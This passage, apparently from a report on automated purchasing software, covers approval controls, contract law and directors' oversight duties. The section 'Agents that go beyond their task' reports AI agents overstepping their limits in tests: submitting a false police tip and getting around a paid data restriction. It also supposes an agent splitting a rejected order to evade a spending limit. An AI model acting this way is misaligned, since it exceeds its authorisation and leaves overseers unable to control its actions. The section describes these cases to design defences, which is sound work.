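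The same reasoning applies to a program because it may follow the wrong instructions, even without any intent to steal. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, rather than the chance that they make things up. An agent with access to e-mail, purchasing and payments can combine duties that companies spent decades separating. If it can also change supplier records, a forged e-mail asking it to update a supplier's bank details may be enough to redirect the next payment.

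The retailer should therefore give each program its own account with only the permissions it needs. The ordering rule's account can create orders with existing suppliers at agreed prices, but it can't add suppliers, change bank details, record deliveries or release payments. Separate accounts also let the retailer switch off one program without stopping the rest.

Before paying, the retailer uses three-way matching, which compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. For example, the retailer orders 400 units at $25 each, the warehouse counts 380, and the supplier bills for 400 at $26, or $10,400. The retailer owes $9,500 for what it received at the agreed price, so matching catches an overcharge of $900. This works only if the count comes from someone who handled the goods. If the ordering account could also record deliveries, it could supply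 two of the three documents.

Matching protects the payment but doesn't catch a bad order. If the retailer orders 4,000 units by mistake and the supplier delivers and bills for 4,000, the purchase order, delivery receipt and invoice all agree.

### When one person approves with another person's permissions

Approval steps can undo the separation of accounts. Software carries out an automatic action under a user account and its permissions, called the delegated identity. For Microsoft's operations agents, this is the creator's account, even when somebody else approves the action.

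Suppose a purchasing manager who may order goods up to $50,000 sets up an agent. While the manager is on holiday, the agent's messages go to an assistant whose limit is $5,000. The agent proposes ordering 400 units for $10,000. The assistant changes the quantity to 1,600, as the approval message allows, and presses Yes. If the flow signs in to the enterprise system as the manager, the system checks the $40,000 order against the manager's limit and accepts it. The assistant has then approved a purchase of eight times the assistant's limit, and the purchasing record names the absent manager.

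The agent's queries also run with the creator's credentials, according to Microsoft, so a recipient may read a summary of figures that they have no permission to open. Microsoft requires recipients to have write permission for the agent, which restricts who can be one. But that permission presumably also lets the people who approve the agent's proposals change its instructions.

The repair has three parts, and the retailer probably needs all of them. It can create the agent from a dedicated account with low limits. The flow can pass the approver's name to the enterprise system, which checks the order against the approver's own limit. The log should record who approved the order, which account placed it, what the agent proposed and what the approver changed. If the log holds only the account name, an investigator may question the wrong person.

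### Agents that go beyond their task

Unlike an ordering rule, an AI agent can look for another way around a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action that its Claude models had taken on real systems without permission, including submitting a sensitive form on a website and getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee.

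*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) describes an automatic action that went wrong. In a test in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around the restriction instead of stopping.

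The police site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal. For a company that runs agents unattended, the delay in discovering the tip is more worrying. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, a period in which the retailer's software places about 3,600 orders.

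These cases come from tests and internal use at an AI company, so they don't show how often a purchasing agent would do the same. But suppose the enterprise system rejects an agent's $100,000 order for 4,000 units because it exceeds the $20,000 limit. The agent could split it into five orders of 800 units, each exactly at the limit. In the agent's records, this might even look like good problem-solving.

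Telling the agent not to split orders may help, but the model may not comply. The enterprise system can enforce the limit by adding up all orders for an item over a week. It can also lock the item after a rejection so that the agent can't try again until a buyer has looked at it. An agent that should only prepare forms doesn't need an account that can submit them. Anthropic took the same approach in its own tests, turning off internet access until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

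Logs matter more for agents than for fixed rules, since nobody can work out afterwards what an agent did by reading its instructions. The log should cover every step, including failed attempts, and the agent's user account shouldn't have permission to change it. Someone also has to read the log, and a weekly list of cases where an agent's order was rejected and it then placed a different one would be short enough to read properly.

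### Releasing new rules and stopping them

Companies often release new software in stages so that a fault affects only part of the business. The retailer might start a new rule on 20 of its 500 items. If the tenfold error happened that week, the rule would order $2 million of goods instead of $50 million. The trial should last longer than ten days to test every item, because the retailer reorders each one about every ten days.

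Knight had also released its code in stages, over several days from July 27. That didn't help because the exchange's programme began only on August 1, and until then the new code had none of the orders it was written to process. A stage provides evidence only if the software does real work in it and somebody compares the results with what they expected.

Knight also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old function, so they began sending runaway orders like the eighth. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle the inputs it will now receive.

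A stop switch should therefore act where orders leave the company. For the retailer, that means suspending the software's account in the enterprise system, because stopping the rule or the agent does not stop flows already under way. Whoever is on duty should be able to do this without asking the rule's owner, and should test it occasionally on an ordinary night. A night's delay costs about $7,000, so there is little reason to hesitate to use the switch.

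Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the loss and judged them sufficient. The SEC found that the first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A better review for the retailer would start with the $50 million night and trace it through the system to see what would stop it.

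### What US law requires

Broker-dealers like Knight must follow an SEC rule on market access. Publicly traded American companies must meet two general requirements on internal controls, the procedures that keep transactions authorised and accounts correct.

Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress extended in 1977, requires such companies to keep accurate records in reasonable detail. They must also have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that they carry out transactions "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization", allow access to assets only with the same authorization, and compare their records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals. "Reasonable" means the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The section also forbids knowingly bypassing these controls.

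An ordering rule runs on a general authorisation, because management approves the rule and nobody approves each order. It is debatable whether that authorisation covers the orders on the $50 million night. The software followed the approved formula, but management surely never meant to authorise orders a hundred times larger than usual. A written limit removes the doubt, because any order above it is clearly unauthorised.

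The word "accounting" also limits which controls count. In 2024, in the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal court in New York held that these controls concern financial accounting and don't extend to cybersecurity in general. A spending limit in the enterprise system is fairly clearly an accounting control, but protecting an agent's password may not be one by itself.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and to publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Management can't call the controls effective if it finds a material weakness, meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a large error in the accounts going uncorrected.

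If the retailer records its $50 million of orders and deliveries correctly, its controls over reporting may be sound even though the purchase was foolish. The faulty reload could still cause an error in the accounts, because companies use demand forecasts, as Cisco did, to decide which stock is worth less than they paid for it. After the orders arrive, the retailer has more than 100 days' supply of each item. The tenfold demand figure makes that look like eleven days' supply, so the software would flag no excess and the accounts might overstate the stock's value.

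### Guidance on AI from 2026

Neither statute mentions AI, but several professional bodies have explained how to apply existing controls to it. Most large American companies assess their controls with a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles to eight types of AI use and sets minimum controls for each. COSO's announcement of the guidance (2026) lists "posting" and "orchestration" among the eight. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) describes these two as automated transaction processing and autonomous task execution, which would include an agent that places orders.

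In June 2026, the association Financial Executives International (FEI) published a framework by accounting executives at large companies. It recommends checking an AI system's results instead of trying to audit its inner workings, and offers four methods that companies can combine. The retailer's tenfold error is a useful test of these methods.

Performance testing compares the system's output with known correct answers. The ordering software would pass, because its calculation was right and only its data were wrong. In multi-model validation, a second model checks the first, but it would also recommend 4,000 units if it used the same data. For this kind of fault, using independent data matters more than adding models. Data analytics, which looks for unusual results, would easily catch the error. A human check would probably catch it too, if someone saw the 500 orders of $100,000 each as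 a group and had time to notice that they were unusual.

Aaron Anderson, a contributor to the FEI framework, describes it as a path to more automation as AI systems prove reliable over time. That is sensible for common errors, but a record of reliability is weak evidence about rare ones. A company could relax its spending limits just because it has never needed them.

Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the American Institute of CPAs advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far a company relies on AI, both in accounting and in other business functions that affect it indirectly. Purchasing is one such function, because an ordering agent's purchases add stock and debts to the accounts.

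The SEC has also put AI on its list of examination priorities for 2027. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing compliance and supervision duties and matches what they have told investors. These examinations cover financial firms such as brokers and investment advisers, not the retailer. The COSO and FEI documents are voluntary, so the retailer would have to adopt them on its own initiative or because its auditor asks about them.

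## Is the company bound by what its software orders or writes?

Within the retailer, a written spending limit determines which orders the software has permission to place, but the supplier has probably never seen that limit. On the night of the faulty reload, the supplier receives an order for 4,000 units of item 317 at $25 each, ten times the usual quantity, and its own sales software confirms the order within seconds. Nobody at either company knows about the order until morning. The supplier then expects $100,000, and the retailer wants to know whether it has to pay.

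### A contract that nobody knew about

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. A purchase order is normally an offer to buy, and the supplier accepts it by confirming it or shipping the goods. Until then the retailer can generally withdraw it, so a buyer who phones suppliers quickly may be able to cancel the orders they have not yet accepted.

Courts judge agreement mainly by what each side outwardly did, so people who sign a contract without reading it are usually bound by it. The same reasoning applies to the retailer, because its staff set up the rule, gave it a user account and let suppliers treat orders from that account as genuine.

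American statutes remove most of the remaining doubt. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model text that states can enact as law. Section 14, as set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when a customer presses a button knowing that this completes the purchase. The section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so the usual rules on mistake and fraud still apply.

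According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the act. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate trade, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws for national legislatures. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024) covers both fixed rules and systems whose output can vary. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the automated steps. Article 7 attributes an automatic action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if there is no agreement, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The action still counts as that person's even if the result was unexpected.

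No country appears to have enacted UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) reported no enactments for 2024, and the status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September lists none, while 87 states have laws based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Some countries already have their own rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act protects automated contracts in much the same words as Article 5 of the model law. A 2025 Commonwealth model law also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* reports that an expert group began work in July 2026 and will help the Commission write model contract terms for AI contracting.

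### Tool or agent?

Lawyers have two ways of explaining why the order binds the retailer. They can treat the software as a tool, so that its output is the retailer's own act. Or they can treat it as something like an agent, which in law means a person who acts for someone else, the principal, within limits the principal sets. A purchasing buyer, for example, is an agent.

Software doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent. The definition, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes in full, requires an agent to agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and software doesn't agree to anything. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) concludes that bots are therefore tools, and adds that the company would be liable as principal even if they were agents. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law.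 The American act uses the phrase "electronic agent", but its official commentary treats the program as a tool, as does UNCITRAL's guide.

The choice of theory could matter when software exceeds a limit. Suppose the retailer has written a $20,000 limit into an AI agent's instructions, but nothing in the enterprise system enforces it, and the agent sends the $100,000 order anyway. On the tool theory, the supplier can ignore the limit, just as it could ignore a note on the buyer's desk. If the software were legally an agent, it would have exceeded its authority. The order would bind the retailer only if the retailer's own conduct had led the supplier to reasonably believe that the software was authorized to place it, which lawyers call apparent authority.

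The two theories often lead to the same result. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that disputes with outsiders depend largely on what the outsider knows about the agent's position. A supplier that has filled the software's orders for a year could reasonably rely on one for $21,000, but it would have more trouble justifying its reliance on one for $100,000. Under the tool theory, the same facts would support a defence of mistake. But a human agent who exceeds their authority may owe the supplier compensation, and software has no money to pay it. If the order didn't bind the retailer, the supplier would have nobody to claim from.

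Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks that agency law stops being useful at exactly the point where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises a bad incentive that Kolt also sees in agency law. A principal's liability for injuries caused by its agent depends partly on how much control the principal had, so a company might reduce its liability by not controlling its AI agent. UNCITRAL's rule on contracts mostly avoids this problem, because control over the settings is only one of the factors its guide lists for deciding who used the system. Others include who deployed it and who benefits from it. For the retailer's orders, all of these factors point to the retailer, even if the software runs on Microsoft's servers.

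### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

A company can sometimes escape a contract if it made a mistake and the other side knew. That defence is harder to apply when programs act for both sides, because neither program knows anything in the legal sense. Singapore's Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped the program that supplied most of the orders on the exchange. With few other orders available, B2C2's program used prices its programmer had set in advance and offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, bought at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed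 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the programmer must have known, or ought to have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and must have acted to take advantage of it. The trial court had considered what Boonen knew when writing the program. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract, so a company may lose the trade if its programmer learns of a fault and leaves the program running.

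Boonen had no such knowledge. The defence also failed because the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange worked, not the terms of the trades, as the Asia Law Network explains. Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would easily have recognised a mistake, because the price was 250 times the market price.

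The majority's test works best for fixed rules, where a court can trace the output back to what the programmer wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines systems that can give different outputs for the same input. If an AI agent sells goods at an absurd price, its programmer may never have chosen any price, so a court can learn little from what the programmer knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the state of mind of companies that use automated systems but left the question to judges.

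### The order for 4,000 units

The supplier has a simple case because it received an order through the usual channel at the agreed price and confirmed it. If the retailer accepts all 4,000 units, it owes $100,000. If it accepts 400 and refuses the other 3,600 before delivery, the supplier can claim its loss on those. At a profit of $5 a unit, that loss might be about $18,000, plus any costs the supplier can't avoid. A supplier that can't resell the goods could claim far more.

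The retailer will plead mistake, and its chances depend on the country. In Singapore, as *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, the common law cancels a contract only if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. American courts generally allow a company to escape a contract if the mistake was basic and material, the company didn't bear the risk of the mistake, and the other side had reason to know. They may also allow it if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The retailer may struggle to show that it didn't bear the risk, since the faulty reload happened in its own data warehouse.

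Article 8, which countries can leave out when they adopt the Model Law, applies only if the retailer could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or ought to have known, that the retailer didn't expect it. A court might find that the retailer could reasonably have expected the order, because data errors are a common hazard of automatic ordering.

The retailer has better evidence about what the supplier knew. The supplier's records show an order for 400 units about every ten days. If it sells the retailer 50 items on that schedule, it normally receives about five orders a night, worth $50,000 in total. That night it received 50 orders worth $5 million. Any salesperson who saw them would have phoned the retailer. If only software handled them, the dispute is about what the supplier ought to have noticed, and under the *Quoine* test a programmer who wrote an ordinary rule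 for accepting orders has done nothing wrong.

The law protects the retailer less when the error is smaller. If the reload had counted every sale twice, the supplier would have received orders for 800 units, which it could easily have taken for a promotion. The retailer would probably have to pay. A $20,000 limit would also let these orders through.

The American act's rule on errors mostly won't help the retailer here. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) notes that the rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program that offers no reasonable way to correct it. In this case, the retailer's own program sent the wrong figure. Section 10 does help companies that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If they agree that the supplier will phone about any order above 800 units, and the supplier doesn't, the retailer may be able to avoid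 an order that the call would have stopped.

Agreeing on the rules beforehand is the best protection for both sides. A draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offers terms that companies can copy into a supply agreement. (The European Law Institute had not adopted the draft of May 2026.) It gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice could decide the case:

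| An outcome is unexpected if it | Does the order for 4,000 units count? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Yes, if the contract sets a maximum of, say, 800 units |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Perhaps, but a court may have to decide |
| departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Probably not, because the software applied the retailer's own formula to wrong data |

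The draft also lets companies list the systems each may use. A retailer that replaces its reorder rule with an AI agent without updating the list could, under one option, have to accept whatever the agent orders, compensate the supplier for any loss and give up the right to claim that an outcome was unexpected.

### What software tells a customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the same website ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund.

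In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha's *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. Other amounts brought the total to 812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

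PYMNTS concludes that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell people on their behalf, but one small-claims case, which doesn't bind other courts, is weak support for such a broad rule. Rivers also compensated Moffatt for a loss caused by relying on a careless statement, and did not enforce the chatbot's promise. Someone who received the same wrong answer but never bought a ticket would have no loss to recover.

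A Chinese court later reached the opposite result in a case about a chatbot's promise, described in Sud.ua's Russian-language report *ИИ пообещал пользователю $14000, если его информация окажется фейком*. A user named Liang asked an AI platform about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated its answer and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot express a legally binding intention, and that the provider had done enough by warning users about errors.

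The two decisions can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, on a website where the airline sold tickets. The platform Liang used was a general source of information, and no reasonable user would think its operator had decided to pay for a wrong answer about a campus. The retailer's position is closer to Air Canada's, because its e-mails concern its own goods and prices.

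A company can limit the damage by correcting the statement quickly. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and one of its founders said so publicly. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a company may also need to find out which other users received the wrong answer. This is easy for a mass e-mail because the mailing program has the list of recipients.

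### The $3 e-mail

Suppose the retailer's discount rule offers item 317 to 6,000 past customers at $3.00 instead of $30. An advertisement usually only invites people to make an offer, which the shop can refuse. But an e-mail to a named customer with an item, a price and an end date may be definite enough to count as an offer. If the website then accepts the customer's order at $3 and confirms it, the customer has a good argument that there is a contract.

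The customer can ask for the item or for the extra cost of buying it elsewhere. At the normal price of $40, that claim is worth $37. A claim like Moffatt's, based on a misleading statement, would usually be worth much less, because it covers only what the customer lost by believing the e-mail. A customer who drove to the shop might recover the cost of the trip.

The retailer's defence is again mistake, and it depends on what each customer knew. In the Singapore case of *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a shop's website listed laser printers at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854, and its software automatically confirmed the orders. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers. The courts refused to enforce the contracts because the buyers knew the price was wrong. A customer who orders one unit of item 317 at $3 may honestly believe it is a clearance sale, but one who orders 500 is in much the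 same position as the printer buyers.

Some American courts go further. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. The Supreme Court of California released the dealer, although the buyer hadn't known of the mistake, because enforcing the contract would have been unconscionable. The retailer would lose only $22 on each unit, which by itself would hardly persuade a court, but it could point to the total loss, which would be $66,000 if half the customers ordered one unit each.

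The e-mail's terms also matter. If the template includes "one per customer, while stocks last", the retailer would lose at most about $11,700, because it has only 534 units. Fighting hundreds of annoyed customers would probably cost more. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* notes that the EU's consumer directives are technology-neutral, so a shop selling there can't avoid them by saying that software wrote the offer.

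### When a message triggers other rules

The discount e-mail is advertising, so it must follow the rules on commercial e-mail even if the price is correct. The US CAN-SPAM Act lets companies send such e-mails without prior consent, but each one must have an accurate sender and subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out. The company must honor opt-out requests within ten business days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 for each unlawful e-mail.

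An automatic rule can easily break the opt-out requirement. The retailer's flow picks recipients from purchase records, which show who bought item 317 but may not show who has unsubscribed. It could then message unsubscribed customers each time the rule runs. The flow should check the unsubscribe list immediately before sending. Orders and delivery notices to suppliers are not advertising and mostly fall outside these requirements.

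EU countries generally require consent before a company sends marketing e-mails to individuals. They make an exception for existing customers if the company advertises its own similar products and lets them refuse both when it collects their address and in every message. The retailer can use this exception to e-mail past buyers only if it gave them that choice.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where a specific law authorizes them, or where they are necessary for a contract with the person. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision. An automatic e-mail telling a customer that the retailer has refused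 them credit would probably fall under the article, while sending every past buyer the same $30 offer would hardly qualify.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person has to approve it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. European regulators also expect the person who reviews a decision to have real influence over it, which a manager who approves 300 credit refusals in nine minutes probably lacks.

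### Who ends up with the loss?

If the retailer has to pay its suppliers, it may try to recover the money from the software vendor. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and in practice they usually depend on the contract between the vendor and its customer. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, and American courts usually enforce these limits between companies. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million on unwanted stock would recover at most 3% of the loss.

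In this case the retailer would probably recover nothing from the vendor, because the vendor's software calculated correctly from data that the retailer's own system had corrupted. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could best have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The retailer would also bear most of the loss under this approach, since it could have set a spending limit. A vendor whose language model invents a quantity would have a much weaker defense.

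Product liability law, which lets people sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it, rarely covers this kind of loss. Most American states follow some version of the economic loss rule, which prevents businesses from using product liability law to recover purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, but it doesn't compensate a company for buying too much stock.

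Insurance may cover part of the loss. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, through the startup Armilla, for claims by customers or others harmed when a company's AI product underperforms. As described, these policies could cover a customer's claim over a wrong e-mail, but a company that bought too much stock would need a policy for its own losses.

The supplier normally can't claim from an employee who orders on the company's behalf, because the contract is with the company. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* adds that a principal must indemnify an agent who acts within their authority, so an analyst who wrote the rule as instructed should not have to pay.

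An employer can sometimes sue a careless employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed a British company to recover damages from a lorry driver whose careless driving had injured a colleague. German courts instead divide the loss by degree of fault. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss for ordinary negligence and may have to pay all of it for gross negligence, though courts often reduce the amount. Few analysts could repay $2 million, so most of the loss stays with the company unless it has a claim against its directors or officers for breaching their own duties.

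## What must directors and officers already do about such systems?

Suppose the retailer is a Delaware company and the faulty reload cost it $2 million after settlements with its suppliers. A shareholder wants its directors and officers to repay the loss. Under present Delaware law, the directors would almost certainly owe nothing. The officers who ran purchasing would probably owe nothing either, though their position is less secure. The answer could change if the software had broken the law or if the directors had ignored a clear warning.

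### What a board may hand over

Delaware's statute lets others manage a company "under the direction of" its board. The retailer places about 18,000 automatic orders a year, and nobody expects directors to review them. The statute reserves some decisions for the board, such as declaring a dividend or recommending a merger, but ordering inventory isn't one of them.

Directors still have to supervise the people they delegate to, and through them the software. *The Board Monitoring Function*, a paper on AI and large public companies, takes a similar view of AI used by the board itself. Directors may use it to help when they are short of time or information, but they remain responsible for the board's decisions.

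A board can delegate more spending than it realizes when a system places many small orders. Many companies set signing limits so that, for example, only the board can approve a contract above $5 million. Each of the retailer's automatic orders is for $10,000, which a junior manager could sign, but the orders total $500,000 a night, or about $180 million a year. Directors would insist on reading a contract of that size, yet they may never have heard of the rule that triggers these orders. They could ask management how much money is spent under each rule in a year, and how much could be spent in one bad night.

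### Care and the business judgment rule

Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. Delaware courts find a breach only in cases of gross negligence, which in company law means conduct "akin to recklessness", according to the Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026).

The best-known breach of the duty of care is in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without a written valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held them grossly negligent. A year later the legislature let companies adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for such breaches, and most large companies now have one. As Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains, these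 clauses don't cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, which include acting in bad faith.

Since 2022 Delaware companies have been able to protect officers in the same way, but only against claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf. The claim for the $2 million belongs to the company, so an officer could still have to pay for gross negligence when a director would not.

The business judgment rule gives both groups further protection. Courts presume that the people who made a decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed it was best for the company. A plaintiff who can't rebut this presumption usually loses, however badly the decision turned out. The rule also protects boards that act cautiously. Mondaq reports that in April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld a supermarket company's decision to suspend and then dismiss a very successful chief executive, and accepted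 that directors may act on credible risks before any harm occurs. For the same reason, a board that switched off a profitable ordering agent because its logs looked strange would be in a strong position.

The rule covers only decisions, including a decision to do nothing. If the retailer's board reads a proposal for a spending limit and votes against it because blocked orders would leave shelves empty, the directors have used their judgment. If they never discuss how the software spends money, they have made no judgment for a court to respect. Even then, if a charter clause protects them from damages for carelessness, the shareholder has to show something worse.

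### Can a director rely on software?

Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An expert must be a "person" with professional competence in the subject, so software almost certainly doesn't qualify.

Most software output reaches directors by one of the other routes. A stock report from the enterprise system is a company record. A forecast that the finance chief presents is a report from an officer, even if a program calculated it. On the morning after the faulty reload, a director who reads that the retailer sold $8 million of goods yesterday is normally entitled to believe it, but not once somebody at the meeting mentions that the bank received only $800,000.

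The vendor is legally a person and may well be an expert in software, but it can't tell the board whether this retailer needs 4,000 units of item 317. Pierluigi Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors who rely on officers, experts or vendors for an AI system must do so on an informed basis and periodically reconsider whether that reliance still makes sense. He thinks a board that adopts a system and never reviews it may get little protection from section 141(e). That seems a fair reading of "good faith", although no Delaware court has yet applied the section to an AI system's advice.

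### How the duty of oversight developed

Charter clauses can't block some claims, and most of those rest on the duty of oversight. In a 1963 case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors needn't look for wrongdoing unless they had reason to suspect it. Later cases changed this rule in several steps.

Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, because their claim was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that gives them the information they need, including information about legal compliance. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" to oversee the company would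 make them liable.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted that test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million because its staff didn't report suspicious transactions. The court classed a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty rather than care, so charter clauses that protect directors from paying damages don't cover it. The AmSouth directors still won because their bank had a reasonable reporting system and nobody had told them that it was failing.

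Shareholders rarely got past the first stage of such a suit until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The lower court dismissed the case because the company had food safety programmes and broadly met the regulator's requirements, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors’ Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks* explains that the complaint alleged the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Management's programmes didn't make up for that. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual and that the claim remains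 among the hardest in company law to win.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss it. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to set up a board committee on safety and to separate the posts of chief executive and chair.

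The step that matters most for purchasing software came in January 2023, when the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer must gather information about the area they run and report serious warnings upwards. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, by Millard, Frank and colleagues, explains that the claim survived because the plaintiffs had said enough about Fairhurst's conscious inaction. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that the court dismissed the claims against the directors on March 1, and it later dismissed the whole case.

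### Which officer answers for the software?

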